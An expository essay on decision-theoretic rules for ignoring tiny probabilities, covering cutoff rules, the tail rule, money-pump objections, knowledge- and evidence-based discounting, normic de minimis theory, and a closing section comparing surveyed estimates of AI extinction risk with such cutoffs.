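| Number | Chance | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 49% | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | 1% | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 52–100 | 49% | $0 | $0 |

The only difference is that B pays $90 more if the number is 50. In both gambles the chance of winning $100 is below the cutoff, so the chooser ignores that prize:

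V(A) = 0.50 × $10 ÷ 0.99 ≈ $5.05

V(B) = 0.49 × $10 ÷ 0.98 = $5.00

There is no tie to break, so she picks A. Raising the prize for number 50 made the gamble look worse to her, because she counts the old prize but ignores the new one.

The same thing can happen with harms. Suppose a treatment has a 3.5% chance of causing a stroke that the patient survives. Someone with a 3% cutoff counts that risk. Now suppose instead that 1% of patients have a fatal stroke and 2.5% have one they survive. Both chances are below her cutoff, so she ignores them and judges the deadlier treatment perfectly safe.

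### Ignoring states

The chooser went wrong by ignoring different numbers for different gambles. She could instead ignore improbable states, and so ignore the same numbers for both gambles. To keep her from dividing states too finely, Kosonen counts two numbers as the same state if each option the chooser is comparing gives the same result on both. For gambles A and B, the numbers 50 and 51 are then separate states with a 1% chance each, and the chooser ignores both. The gambles tie at $5, and the full expected value breaks the tie in favour of B.

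But the states now depend on which options she compares. In one version, she compares two at a time. Kosonen uses three new gambles and a cutoff of 2% to show that this can produce circular preferences.

| Number | Chance | Gamble P | Gamble Q | Gamble R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3–100 | 98% | $0 | $10 | $1 |

When she compares P with Q, the numbers 1 and 2 form one state with a 2% chance, which is just large enough to count. P is worth $20 and Q is worth $10, so she prefers P. When she compares Q with R, only number 1 is a separate state, and she ignores it. Q is then worth $10 and R is worth $1, so she prefers Q. When she compares R with P, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, and she ignores both. R is then worth $1 and P is worth nothing, so she prefers R. Because she prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, a dealer can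 use her as a money pump. If she holds R, the dealer can charge her a small fee to exchange it for Q, another to exchange Q for P, and a third to exchange P for R. She ends up with R again and less money.

She can avoid the circle by comparing all the available options at once. When she can choose among P, Q and R, she ignores the numbers 1 and 2 and chooses Q. If someone then withdraws R, the two numbers merge into one state that she no longer ignores, and she switches to P. It is hard to see why withdrawing an option she had rejected should affect which danger or prize she takes seriously.

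Both versions also fail when separate coins decide the results.

| Prize | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 (tails) | 49% | 49% |
| $10 (heads) | 50% | 49% |
| $100 (edge) | 1% | 2% |

With a 3% cutoff, the chooser ignores every state in which either coin lands on its edge. Coin A is then worth $5.05 and coin B is worth $5.00, so she prefers A. Yet both coins give a 51% chance of at least $10, and B gives twice the chance of $100. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize and a better chance of reaching some level.

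A third version compares each gamble separately with doing nothing. Its states no longer depend on the other options, so its preferences never form a cycle. But it groups the numbers 50 and 51 together for original gamble B but not for original gamble A, which brings back the prices of $5.00 and $5.05 and the violation of dominance.

### Chances of at least so much

Kosonen's next rule, stochastic discounting, applies the cutoff to the chance of winning at least a given amount, rather than exactly that amount. The chooser starts with the smallest prize and multiplies it by the chance of winning at least that much. For each larger prize, she adds the amount by which it exceeds the previous one, multiplied by the chance of winning at least the larger prize, and stops when that chance falls below the cutoff. She treats losses the same way and adds the two totals. If two options tie, she compares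 their full expected values.

| | Chance of at least $10 | Chance of at least $100 | Value with a 3% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 51% | 1% (ignored) | $5.10 |
| Gamble B | 51% | 2% (ignored) | $5.10 |

The full expected values are $6.00 for A and $6.90 for B, so she chooses B. The same reasoning gives the right answer for the two coins. A prize that is too good to count is treated as the next best one, so raising a prize can't make a gamble worse.

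This rule prefers the white pill even without a tie-breaker, but only because the yellow pill's probability of curing her headache is 0.9999999. The rule ignores the death, so the yellow pill is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent less than the white one, as if the one in 10 million chance of dying were a one in 10 million chance of still having a headache. A penny off the price would again make her buy the yellow pill.

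The rule also needs a zero point that separates gains from losses. Kosonen considers an objective neutral level, which means judging outcomes by the chooser's total. Suppose her cutoff is 2%, and she can take $1 for certain or a gamble with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining $10. If she has no money, she ignores the loss and gambles. If she has $2,000, she would still have $1,000 after the loss, so the gamble lowers her chance of having more than that from 100% to 99%. She can't ignore that difference, so she takes the dollar. Applied to the whole world's history, this version could require someone to start counting a small risk of disaster because she learned that the distant past was happier than she thought. Measuring changes from the status quo avoids this, so Kosonen thinks it better fits the motive for ignoring small chances.

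### The tail rule, step by step

Beckstead and Thomas proposed the tail rule as a cleaned-up version of Monton's and Nicholas Smith's view. It needs no zero point because it only orders outcomes from worst to best. For example, a patient with a cutoff of 1 in 1,000 might be considering an operation on her painful knee. She values a cure at $20,000 and avoiding death at $10 million.

| Outcome | Value | Chance | After trimming | After rescaling |
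|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | −$10,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0 |
| No change | $0 | 0.1996 | 0.1990 | 0.1994 |
| Cure | $20,000 | 0.8000 | 0.7990 | 0.8006 |

She removes 0.001 of probability from the bottom, which takes away the whole chance of death, 0.0004, and 0.0006 from the next worst outcome. She then removes 0.001 from the top, all of it from the chance of a cure. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.998, so she divides each by 0.998. Under the tail rule, the operation is worth 0.8006 × $20,000, or about $16,012. Its full expected value is $16,000 − $4,000 = $12,000. If the operation costs $14,000, she should have it under the tail rule but not under expected value, and about four of every 10,000 patients who follow the tail rule here die.

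Pruss suggests a similar rule that applies half the cutoff to each end and replaces the extreme outcomes with the nearest remaining ones instead of dropping them. A death on the operating table then counts as an operation that didn't help the knee.

The tail rule satisfies dominance. Gambles A and B tie at about $5.11, and the full expected value favours B. The rule also works for gambles in which each outcome is improbable. If 8 billion people each face an independent 1 in 500 chance of death, a chooser who trims a probability of 1 in 10,000 from each end of the distribution is left with death tolls very close to 16 million.

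The tail rule also softens the jump at the cutoff that made the commuter treat two nearly identical roads in opposite ways. With a cutoff of one in a million, the rule counts only the part of a risk above one in a million. A risk of 1.00001 in a million therefore counts for almost nothing, and the commuter can drive on both days. But the rule understates every risk above the cutoff by one in a million. If 8 billion people each face a risk of two in a million, applying the rule to each person separately counts only 8,000 of the 16,000 expected deaths.

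### A cutoff that other dangers use up

The tail rule ignores only the worst part of everything that might happen, so what it ignores depends on the other dangers a person faces. Buffon's man of 56 already has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within a day. That is more than a cutoff of one in a million, so the yellow pill's extra risk of one in 10 million counts in full. At $10 million per life, he should pay up to $1 more for the white pill. Almost everyone's chance of dying within a year is far above one in a million, so a person who looked a year ahead could hardly ever ignore an added risk of death.

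In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney shows that the same thing happens with large prizes. Suppose a chooser can save one person for certain or take a 2 in a billion chance of saving a billion people. Under the tail rule with a cutoff of one in a million, she should save the one. But if the billion people already have an even chance of being saved, and she can raise it by 2 in a billion, the whole increase counts under the rule and she should abandon the one person. Most people who dislike the first gamble would presumably dislike the second. Tarsney thinks nearly every practical choice is of the second kind. A voter, for example, slightly raises her candidate's chance of winning, which was already between zero and one.

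A gambler could try to ignore small changes in probability wherever they occur, but Tarsney proves that this makes her preferences circular. In an imaginary lottery, for example, a machine draws one of a million numbers, and she dies if it is on her list. For each number she adds, she or her family receives $1 whatever happens. Each addition raises her chance of death by one in a million, so if she always prefers the sure dollar, she adds every number and is certain to die. She prefers each list to the one before it but also prefers the empty list to the full one. The tail rule prevents this only because it ignores the first number and counts the rest.

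Tarsney admits that the circles can be very long. Someone who ignores only changes below 10⁻¹⁵ would need at least 10¹⁵ steps to complete one, which makes her difficult to exploit. He still considers circular preferences a very serious problem. He suggests that rationality may require neither taking the gamble nor refusing it, so that someone could have no settled preference between the two.

Cibinel had raised a similar difficulty for defenders of cutoffs. When every outcome of a gamble is improbable, they need a procedure for deciding which ones to keep, and Cibinel argued that it will either give fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected value or lead to circular preferences. The rules above illustrate both possibilities. The tail rule avoids circular preferences but lets a tiny increase in an even chance outweigh a certain life. Comparing states two at a time could ignore that increase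 by treating it as a separate state, but that method produced the circle from P to Q to R and back.

Another response is to apply the tail rule only to the changes an option makes to the status quo. Buffon's man could then ignore the yellow pill's danger, however likely he was to die of something else. But Wilkinson has proved that a view that rejects fanaticism must either sometimes violate stochastic dominance or let background facts matter even when the choice doesn't affect them. Kosonen notes that rules about changes to the status quo sometimes violate dominance.

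### Mixing gambles

Another problem with the stochastic and tail rules is that they violate Independence, an axiom of orthodox theory. Under Independence, if X is better than Y, then for any probability p above zero, a chance p of X and otherwise Z is better than the same chance of Y and otherwise Z. If a person prefers tea to coffee, she should also prefer a lottery ticket that might win tea to one with the same chance of winning coffee, as long as losing gives her the same thing in both cases. Expected value satisfies the axiom because p × EV(X) is larger than p × EV(Y) when X is better, and Z adds the same amount to both.

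A cutoff breaks it because mixing a gamble with something else shrinks the gamble's probabilities. Kosonen's example has a $1 prize and a $1 million loss. The loss can be as bad as we like, so we can replace it with death and raise the prize to $100. Suppose a coin toss pays $100 on heads and kills you on tails. Any sensible person would rather get nothing than toss this coin.

An urn holds two red balls and 98 white ones. Two tickets each pay $100 if a white ball is drawn. If a red ball is drawn, one ticket pays nothing and the other gives the coin toss.

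| | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 98 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing if red | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Toss if red | Death | $100 | $100 |

By Independence, the ticket that pays nothing on red is better. A person who follows the tail rule with a 1% cutoff prefers the ticket with the toss. She trims away its whole chance of death, so she values it at $100. She trims away only half the other ticket's chance of paying nothing, so she values that one at $97 ÷ 0.98, or about $98.98. The stochastic rule with a 2% cutoff also ranks the ticket with the toss higher, at $99 against $98. Both rules would still rank it higher if tails meant the death of everyone on Earth.

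### A seller with two offers

Suppose this person already holds the ticket with the toss. Before the draw, a seller offers to replace it with an otherwise identical ticket that pays 50 cents less whatever happens. He adds that if she refuses and draws a red ball, he will let her exchange the toss for nothing.

Looking ahead, she knows she would accept the exchange after a red ball, because the toss would then give her a 50% chance of dying. So if she refuses the 50-cent offer, she has a 98% chance of $100 and a 2% chance of nothing, which is worth $98.98 under her rule. If she accepts, she has a 99% chance of $99.50 and a 1% chance of death, which is worth $99.50 under her rule, so she takes the offer.

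She now has her original ticket and 50 cents less. If she had refused both offers, she would have been 50 cents better off however the ball and the coin came out. She has paid to give up her chance to escape the toss, which leaves her with a 1% chance of death. At $10 million per life, that is as bad as losing $100,000.

Kosonen points out that judging relevantly similar choices together, as Monton and Nicholas Smith propose, doesn't help here, because the seller makes two different offers, each only once.

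Kosonen considers another defence in more detail. A resolute chooser makes a plan and sticks to it unless something unexpected happens. She could plan to refuse both offers and so keep her 50 cents. But if she draws a red ball, the plan requires her to toss the coin, with an even chance of death, when she could walk away having lost nothing. Kosonen writes that "no reasonable view recommends this". A defender might reply that choices that look unreasonable on their own can make sense as part of a good plan. Kosonen answers that no plan could justify this one, and that with slightly different numbers the red ball would make death almost certain instead of 50% likely.

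It might also matter which ticket, if any, she starts with. If her rule measures changes from what she already holds, she will correctly prefer the ticket that pays nothing on red, and the seller can't exploit her. But if she holds neither ticket when the seller offers them, she pays for the worse one again.

Kosonen's final case has no seller. The person can decide in advance, for free, what she will do if she draws a red ball. Under the tail and stochastic rules, she should commit to the toss. She would then give up the chance to see the ball before deciding and bind herself to a gamble she would refuse if offered it directly. Kosonen concludes that the best versions of the rule also face serious problems, and that it is still unclear whether any fully reasonable theory ignores small chances.

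Kosonen mentions a possible objection that this argument assumes its conclusion, since someone who thinks a 1% chance of death is negligible has already accepted the ticket with the toss. But that person's judgements before and after the draw still conflict. She learns nothing from the ball that she hadn't already allowed for, yet she regards the same toss as harmless before the draw and as a terrible danger after it.

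A lower cutoff greatly reduces what the seller can gain. With a cutoff of one in a million and a suitably larger urn, he could charge at most about a hundredth of a cent. But the person would still accept a one in a million chance of death that she could have avoided for less than that, even though avoiding it is worth $10 at $10 million per life.

### What the alternatives give up

Defenders of cutoffs can reply that every other theory also gives up something plausible. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must have one of three unattractive features. They illustrate this with a case in which the devil repeatedly offers someone a longer life at slightly lower odds.

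- A reckless theory accepts fanaticism, so a large enough prize can make up for any odds.
- A timid theory says that somewhere a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however small we require the drop to be.
- A non-transitive theory says that A can be better than B, and B better than C, although A is not better than C.

If a theory is transitive and not timid, it ranks the nearly hopeless gamble at the end of a chain of offers like the devil's above the sure good at the start, so it is reckless.

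The tail rule is timid, which has strange results. Suppose that, whatever we do, there is a chance just below the cutoff that a billion happy people will live in a distant galaxy. We can add a minute chance that a billion will live here instead, which lifts the total chance above the cutoff. Or we can ensure that, if the distant galaxy fills, a trillion times as many people live here, which leaves the total chance unchanged. Under the tail rule, the first option is better, although the second offers a trillion times as many lives here at more than a trillion times the probability. The second would be the obvious choice if the distant galaxy were not involved.

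An upper limit on value is timid too, and Beckstead and Thomas raise a similar objection to it. If enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies, the world would be close to the limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value. Tarsney adds that a limit doesn't reliably prevent fanatical choices. Someone who thinks humanity will probably have a wonderful future may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life, because in most of the futures she expects, one more life adds almost no value.

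Maximizing expected value with no limit on value is reckless. As Kosonen notes, it makes the St Petersburg game worth more than any prize the game could pay. She adds that people who set no limit on value are open to money pumps of their own, because they violate a version of Independence for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanaticism, with a few widely accepted assumptions, also makes any chance of an infinitely good outcome better than any finite good. Someone who accepted this would spend her life pursuing the most likely route to infinite value, however unlikely it was. Giving up transitivity avoids both timidity and recklessness, but it allows the circular preferences that the dealer exploited with gambles P, Q and R.

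So the money pump alone can't refute cutoffs. But expected value's problems come from unlimited prizes, while the pump against the tail rule needs only a $100 ticket and one person's life. When the worst possible outcome is the death of people now alive, expected value is neither reckless nor vulnerable to these pumps, so someone who adopts a cutoff accepts its problems for protection they don't need.

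## 2022–2026: replacing the fixed number with evidence or normality

The tail rule and its rivals leave the choice of cutoff as arbitrary as before, so some philosophers have proposed other reasons to leave a possibility out of a decision. Depending on the proposal, people may ignore possibilities that they know won't happen, that their evidence is too coarse to measure, or that are so abnormal they would need a special explanation if they happened.

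### Ignoring what you know won't happen

In work published in 2024, the philosopher Frank Hong explored the idea that people should take everything they know for granted when they make decisions. *Tiny probabilities of great value* calls this knowledge-based discounting. If K stands for everything the chooser knows, the value of an option X is

V(X) = Σ p(o | K) × v(o)

Any outcome that K rules out has zero probability given K, so it drops out of the sum. Pascal can keep his wallet because he knows the mugger has no magical powers, and he doesn't have to choose a cutoff such as one in a million or one in a quadrillion.

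The rule's implications are less clear when people know the odds. Kosonen notes that philosophers often deny that anyone can know, just from the odds, that a lottery ticket will lose. If they are right, the rule ignores nothing in the St Petersburg game. Otherwise, someone has to say how probable a loss must be before people can know it will happen, though that threshold may be vague.

Counting such beliefs as knowledge also leads to a bad result when 8 billion people each face an independent 1 in 10 million chance of death. If someone can know from those odds that one given person will survive, she can know the same about every other person. If she then takes each person's survival for granted, she must treat it as certain that nobody will die, although the chance of that is about 1 in 10³⁴⁷.

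Kosonen, who wrote an unpublished paper on the subject with Tomi Francis, shows that a seller can exploit the rule too. Suppose a lottery draws seven numbers from 49, and a player knows something won't happen if its chance is below one in a million. Two tickets carry the same seven numbers. Ticket A pays a great prize if all seven come up, and ticket B pays a modest one if at least five do.

| | Prize | Chance of winning at first | Chance once she learns that at least five came up |
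|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $100 million | 1 in 86 million | 1 in 18,376 |
| Ticket B | $1,000 | 1 in 4,675 | Certain |

At first she knows that A will lose, so it is worth nothing to her, while B is worth about 21 cents. She holds B, and a dealer promises to let her swap it for A if at least five of her numbers come up. She can see that she would accept, because she would no longer know that A had lost, and a 1 in 18,376 chance of $100 million is worth about $5,400. But for now she thinks the swap would replace a ticket that might win with one that can't. So when the dealer offers to cancel it for ten cents, she pays, although she could have kept B for free by declining the swap later. Someone who maximised expected value would have welcomed the swap, since A is worth about $1.16 from the start.

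This happens because she can lose knowledge as new evidence comes in. Kosonen mentions a possible escape, the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. The player would then either not know that A will lose or also know that B will lose, and she wouldn't pay the dealer in either case. But suppose she claims to know that B will lose. If she heard that at least four of her numbers had come up, she would have a 1 in 23 chance of at least five and could no longer claim to know that B will lose. To be sure of keeping her knowledge, she would have to know now that she won't get four. By the same reasoning, she would have to know that she won't get three, even though the chance of getting three is about 1 in 20. It is much more sensible to say that she never knew A would lose, and then the rule ignores nothing in this lottery.

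The rule therefore works best for outlandish claims like the mugger's. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) finds a limit even there, because people can be unsure about morality as well as facts. Someone might give a small probability to the absolutist view that killing an innocent person is infinitely bad. Baker thinks it would be overconfident to claim to know that all such views are false, so if she weighs moral theories by their probabilities, an infinite penalty will still decide her choices. He also argues that knowledge needs a margin for error. A person who glances into a hall and judges that it holds at least fifty people knows this only if it holds more than fifty. Similarly, someone who rejects moral theories whose stakes are above some level can't know that a theory right at that level is false.

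### Ignoring what the evidence can't measure

Hayley Clatterbuck's essay for Rethink Priorities separates known chances from doubt about how the world works. At a well-regulated casino, a roulette wheel lands on red with a chance of 18/38, or about 47%. At an unfamiliar casino, a player might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair or that somebody has rigged it to land on black every time. Her probability of red is then

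0.5 × 18/38 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.24

Neither wheel lands on red 24% of the time, so the figure expresses the player's doubt about which wheel she is playing. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion likewise expresses his doubt about whether the mugger can do magic, since it isn't based on any observed frequency.

Clatterbuck defends ignoring small probabilities that come from doubt about which model is right, when the evidence is too coarse to show how small they are. She compares evidence to a microscope, which can't separate two points that are too close together. Weather forecasters may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but perhaps not 11% from 12%. For a very remote possibility, the evidence is often too coarse to distinguish a tiny probability from zero. Clatterbuck leaves open whether people may ignore small known chances.

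Suppose 1,000 volunteers take a vaccine in a small trial and all survive. That result is almost certain if the vaccine kills one person in 10 million, and still about 90% likely if it kills one in 10,000. So the trial can hardly distinguish a vaccine that would kill 800 of the world's 8 billion people if everyone took it from one that would kill 800,000.

Coarse evidence matters most when tiny chances favor opposite choices. In an example Rethink Priorities takes from Monton, a mugger asks a woman for her wallet, which contains $1, and promises her $1 billion tomorrow. If the chance that he will pay is one in a billion, the promise is worth $1. But a second mugger might come along and offer $2 billion to anyone who still has a wallet. If the chance of that is above 1 in 2 billion, she should refuse the first mugger, and if it is below, she should accept. She has no way to know which is true,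 so Monton would have her ignore both chances.

Rethink Priorities argues that this version of rounding down avoids many of the problems of a fixed cutoff. The quality of the evidence sets the cutoff, so physicists with precise measurements could take account of far smaller probabilities than someone forecasting the next century. The principles of rational choice also stay the same at every probability, but people can't apply them when the evidence is too weak. And if the evidence shows that one of two tiny risks is larger, the chooser may count both and avoid the larger. Rethink Priorities concedes that some arbitrariness remains. If the owner of the wallet is 75% confident that the chance of a second mugger is above 1 in 2 billion, it is unclear whether she is uncertain enough to round it down.

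The danger of ignoring something important is harder to remove. Return to the asteroid that will destroy the Earth unless a missile hits it, but suppose a missile's chance of success is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. If launching one costs $10,000, and success would save 8 billion lives worth $10 million each, a launch is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above

10,000 / (8,000,000,000 × 10,000,000) = 1 in 8 trillion

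Only the lowest nine-thousandth of the range falls below that figure, yet rounding down would put the chance at zero, so nobody would launch. Clatterbuck thinks such cases cast the most doubt on her view. Her best answer draws on the philosopher Sarah Moss, who holds that people may act on any probability their evidence allows and may choose it for practical reasons. Wasting a missile is much less serious than losing the Earth, so on this view people should choose a higher probability and launch.

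That is good advice, but it leaves little to ignore when lives are at stake. The danger from a cheaper vaccine is also one-sided, because its extra risk of death is weighed against only a small saving. Without the precaution, a company could make its vaccine's risk easier to ignore by testing it less. The planner who has seen only 1,000 survivors should therefore use a figure near the top of her range. Her trial can't rule out a death rate of about 3 in 1,000 with the usual 95% confidence, and that rate would mean 24 million deaths worldwide. She should ask for a much larger trial.

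Rounding down is easier to defend when an action might either prevent a disaster or cause one. In the essay's example, the missile might save the Earth, but a terrorist might also steal it and use it to knock an asteroid towards us. This resembles dropping a pencil, where the chances of ending the world by acting and by not acting seem to cancel.

The evidence must also allow a probability of zero before the chooser may pick it. Clatterbuck notes that this condition may be too easy to meet, because deterministic models give many events a probability of zero. Anyone who took such a model seriously could then almost always round down. A gentler way to treat a poorly supported estimate is to move it towards what is typical of similar cases, which reduces wild estimates without setting any to zero.

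None of this is a reason to ignore the 800 deaths in the opening case, where the chance is known to be one in 10 million.

### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2024), keeps a threshold but applies it to abnormality instead of probability. Abnormality measures how much more explanation would be needed if an event happened than if it didn't, given the chooser's evidence. In a fair lottery with 10 million tickets, nobody has to explain why a particular ticket won, but a bridge collapse the day after engineers inspected and approved the bridge would need an explanation, even if the chance of a collapse was greater than one in 10 million.

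In the theory, each state S has a probability Pr(S) and an abnormality ab(S), which is a whole number from zero upwards or infinity. The chooser may ignore every state whose abnormality is above a threshold t. If N is the claim that none of the ignored states obtains, and u(A, S) is the value of action A in state S, then

NDEU(A) = Σ Pr(S | N) × u(A, S)

Normic de minimis expected utility (NDEU) is the expected value of an action when the chooser assumes that nothing too abnormal will happen ("normic" means concerned with what is normal). One decision procedure selects the actions with the highest NDEU, and the other selects those with the highest ordinary expected value (EU). The theory permits any action that either procedure selects and prohibits the rest.

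Having two procedures leaves an odd gap in the permitted choices. Suppose a newly inspected boiler has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing its owner, and her death would be abnormal enough to ignore. A $60 alarm would remove the danger, and a $20 alarm would halve it. At $10 million per life, her expected loss, including the price of any alarm, is $60 with the better alarm, $70 with the cheaper one and $100 with neither. EU selects the better alarm and NDEU selects no alarm. Under the theory, she may therefore buy the $60 alarm or no alarm, but not the $20 one.

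The theory handles known odds better than a probability cutoff does. If all we know about an act is that it kills one person in 10 million at random, a death needs no special explanation, so nobody may ignore the risk. The commuter with two nearly identical roads would also treat them alike, as long as a fatal crash would need equal explanation on both. But someone still has to choose t, and Smith gives no general way to do it.

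### Three objections and Smith's replies

Lundgren and Stefánsson argued in 2020 that any threshold for negligible risks either requires people to ignore things they shouldn't, such as a person's certain death, or is useless to people with limited information. They later raised three objections to Smith's theory, and he answered them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

One objection is that the theory permits choices that violate dominance, as the naive rule does with the white and yellow pills. Smith offers two answers. One is to accept the result, on the grounds that anyone entitled to ignore a state is entitled to treat two actions as equal if they differ only in that state. The other is to break ties by ordinary expected utility. Tie-breaking works better here than for the naive rule, because the chooser ignores the same states for every action she compares.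 A dominant action therefore can't have a lower NDEU than the action it dominates, and if the two tie, the tie-breaker selects the dominant one. For symmetry, Smith suggests that NDEU could also break ties in expected utility. As with the naive rule, though, breaking ties by expected utility doesn't help if the deadlier option is a penny cheaper, because the options no longer tie.

Lundgren and Stefánsson's second objection is that the theory would let people ignore diabetes, Addison's disease and hypothyroidism, which are all abnormal conditions with effective treatments. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. If a patient had symptoms, those symptoms would need explaining if the patient were healthy, so the illness would no longer be abnormal enough to ignore. Some illnesses, such as early Lyme disease, may have no symptoms. Smith imagines wondering whether he has Lyme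 disease while booking a trip, and thinks he is allowed to ignore the possibility because he has no symptoms and knows of no tick bite.

That seems right for a traveller, but the objection was about illnesses that can be dealt with easily. Roughly 1 in 3,000 babies is born with an underactive thyroid. Most look healthy at birth, but without treatment the condition can cause severe intellectual disability. Doctors can detect it with a blood test and treat it with a daily tablet. If a healthy-looking baby with the condition is as abnormal as a symptomless traveller with Lyme disease, Smith's theory permits parents either to take the possibility into account or to ignore it and skip the test to save the baby a pinprick. Few doctors would accept that both choices are reasonable.

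In the third case, Lundgren and Stefánsson say that dangerous levels of radon in building materials would be very abnormal, yet nobody should ignore the possibility. Smith denies that they would be abnormal if all we know is that levels are low on average, because that statistical fact doesn't make a high reading in one sample need special explanation. If inspectors had thoroughly tested the materials and found them safe, a high level would need explaining, and a builder might then ignore the possibility.

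This reply is hard to reconcile with the one about Lyme disease. The traveller's main reason for thinking himself healthy is also a statistical fact: few people without symptoms or a known bite have the disease. If that fact is enough to make his being ill abnormal, low average radon levels might make a high level abnormal too. If it isn't enough, he is not entitled to ignore the possibility that he is ill. The baby's case is uncertain for the same reason.

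Lundgren and Stefánsson also object more generally that the most extreme risks should never count as negligible. Smith accepts that his theory can ignore them and defends this with the grocery trip that might start a nuclear war. On his theory, the shopper may ignore the war and go to the nearer shop, because a war that began this way would need a great deal of explanation. Suppose the road to the nearer shop adds a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of a war that would kill everyone. The expected number of deaths is eight millionths, which at $10 million per life is as bad as losing $80, and that could easily outweigh any saving on groceries. If the chance is 10⁻¹⁸, the equivalent loss is eight cents, which hardly matters. Nobody can say which number is nearer the truth. Rethink Priorities' advice to take precautions against a one-sided danger could send her to the farther shop, so Smith's theory fits this case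 better.

### Does abnormality add up?

Smith's measure also behaves differently from probability when someone divides a risk. Instead of adding up, abnormality follows the axioms of ranking theory, in which

ab(E or F) = the smaller of ab(E) and ab(F)

An event that could happen in several ways is therefore exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. This solves the problem of Boris and Doris, the commanders whose missiles were equally likely to hit civilians. If hitting either the building with 99 people or the one with 101 is normal enough to count, then at least one of the two separate possibilities is too. Since the buildings differ only in the number of people inside, both possibilities count, so Doris can't escape her risk by describing it in more detail.

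But the same axiom lets a chooser ignore harm that is almost certain. Suppose a vaccine is dangerous only to people with a rare allergy. Doctors test all 8 billion people and vaccinate only those who pass. The test occasionally misses the allergy, so each vaccinated person has a one in 10 million chance of dying. Each death would need a special explanation, such as a faulty test or a mislabelled sample, so say that each has an abnormality of 3 and the threshold is 2. The abnormality of at least one death occurring is then also 3, however many people take the vaccine. A health planner is then allowed to assume that nobody will die, and to choose this vaccine over a perfectly safe one that costs a penny more. About 800 people will die. The formula conditions on N, the claim that no ignored state obtains, and here N has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁴⁷.

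The axiom makes it hard for a defender to answer that, with so many people, some deaths are to be expected and a total of zero would need explaining. If at least one death has an abnormality of zero, then some particular person's death must also have an abnormality of zero. Everyone passed the same test, so the same is true of everyone's death. The planner may therefore ignore one person's risk only if she may ignore all the deaths together. But a doctor whose only patient had passed the test could presumably ignore his risk, even though her evidence about him would be no better than the planner's.

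Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson also criticised the normic theory of risk in 2024, partly on the grounds that risks add up. Smith (2026), in *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk*, replies that reinterpreting the theory, particularly what it means for a risk to be as high as possible, can avoid their criticisms "to an extent". He adds that their own theory is very similar to the probabilistic one and may share its faults. The planner's problem is that, under the normic theory, 8 billion low risks combine into one that is no higher. A new account of the highest risks would help her only if it also changed how low risks combine.

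Smith could instead let people ignore abnormal states only when their total probability is small. The planner could then no longer ignore the deaths, since somebody will almost certainly die, while the shopper could still ignore the war. But this rule would need a maximum for the total, and that maximum would be a cutoff on probability.

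## 2018–2026: published estimates of AI extinction risk compared with the cutoffs

For most dangers, it matters a great deal whether someone compares a cutoff with one person's risk or with the chance of the whole event. If a disaster has probability p and kills a share f of everyone alive, the average per-person risk is

r = p × f

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding and killing 80 of the world's 8 billion people. Then f, the fraction of people killed, is 1 in 100 million, and the average risk per person is 1 in 100 billion. That is far below Borel's limit of 1 in a million, but nobody should ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion.

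Extinction kills everyone, so the fraction of people killed, f, is 1, and each person's risk of death, r, equals the probability of extinction, p. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for each person, whatever the size of the population. A cutoff therefore gives the same result whether a citizen or her government applies it.

This equality holds for people who are alive when the disaster happens. Many published estimates cover a whole century, and most people alive today will die of something else before it ends. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over 100 years, someone with 40 years left has about a 4% chance of dying in the extinction.

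Estimates of the probability of extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) are often called p(doom). According to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), researchers mostly worry that people will lose control of AI systems as they give these systems more autonomy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

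Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Kosonen uses the 2016 results, which Grace and others published in 2018. The question set no deadline, and the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers to an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"; its *FAQ* gives the wording of each. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause this, 5% for the chance that they would do so within the next 100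 years, and 10% for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it.

These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster and so can't be more likely than all of them combined. People tend to answer in round numbers, and different people answered each version, so the gap may not mean much. But it does suggest that the medians aren't reliable to within a factor of two.

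AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the median answer to the general question had risen to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concludes from this range that the field can't agree on anything.

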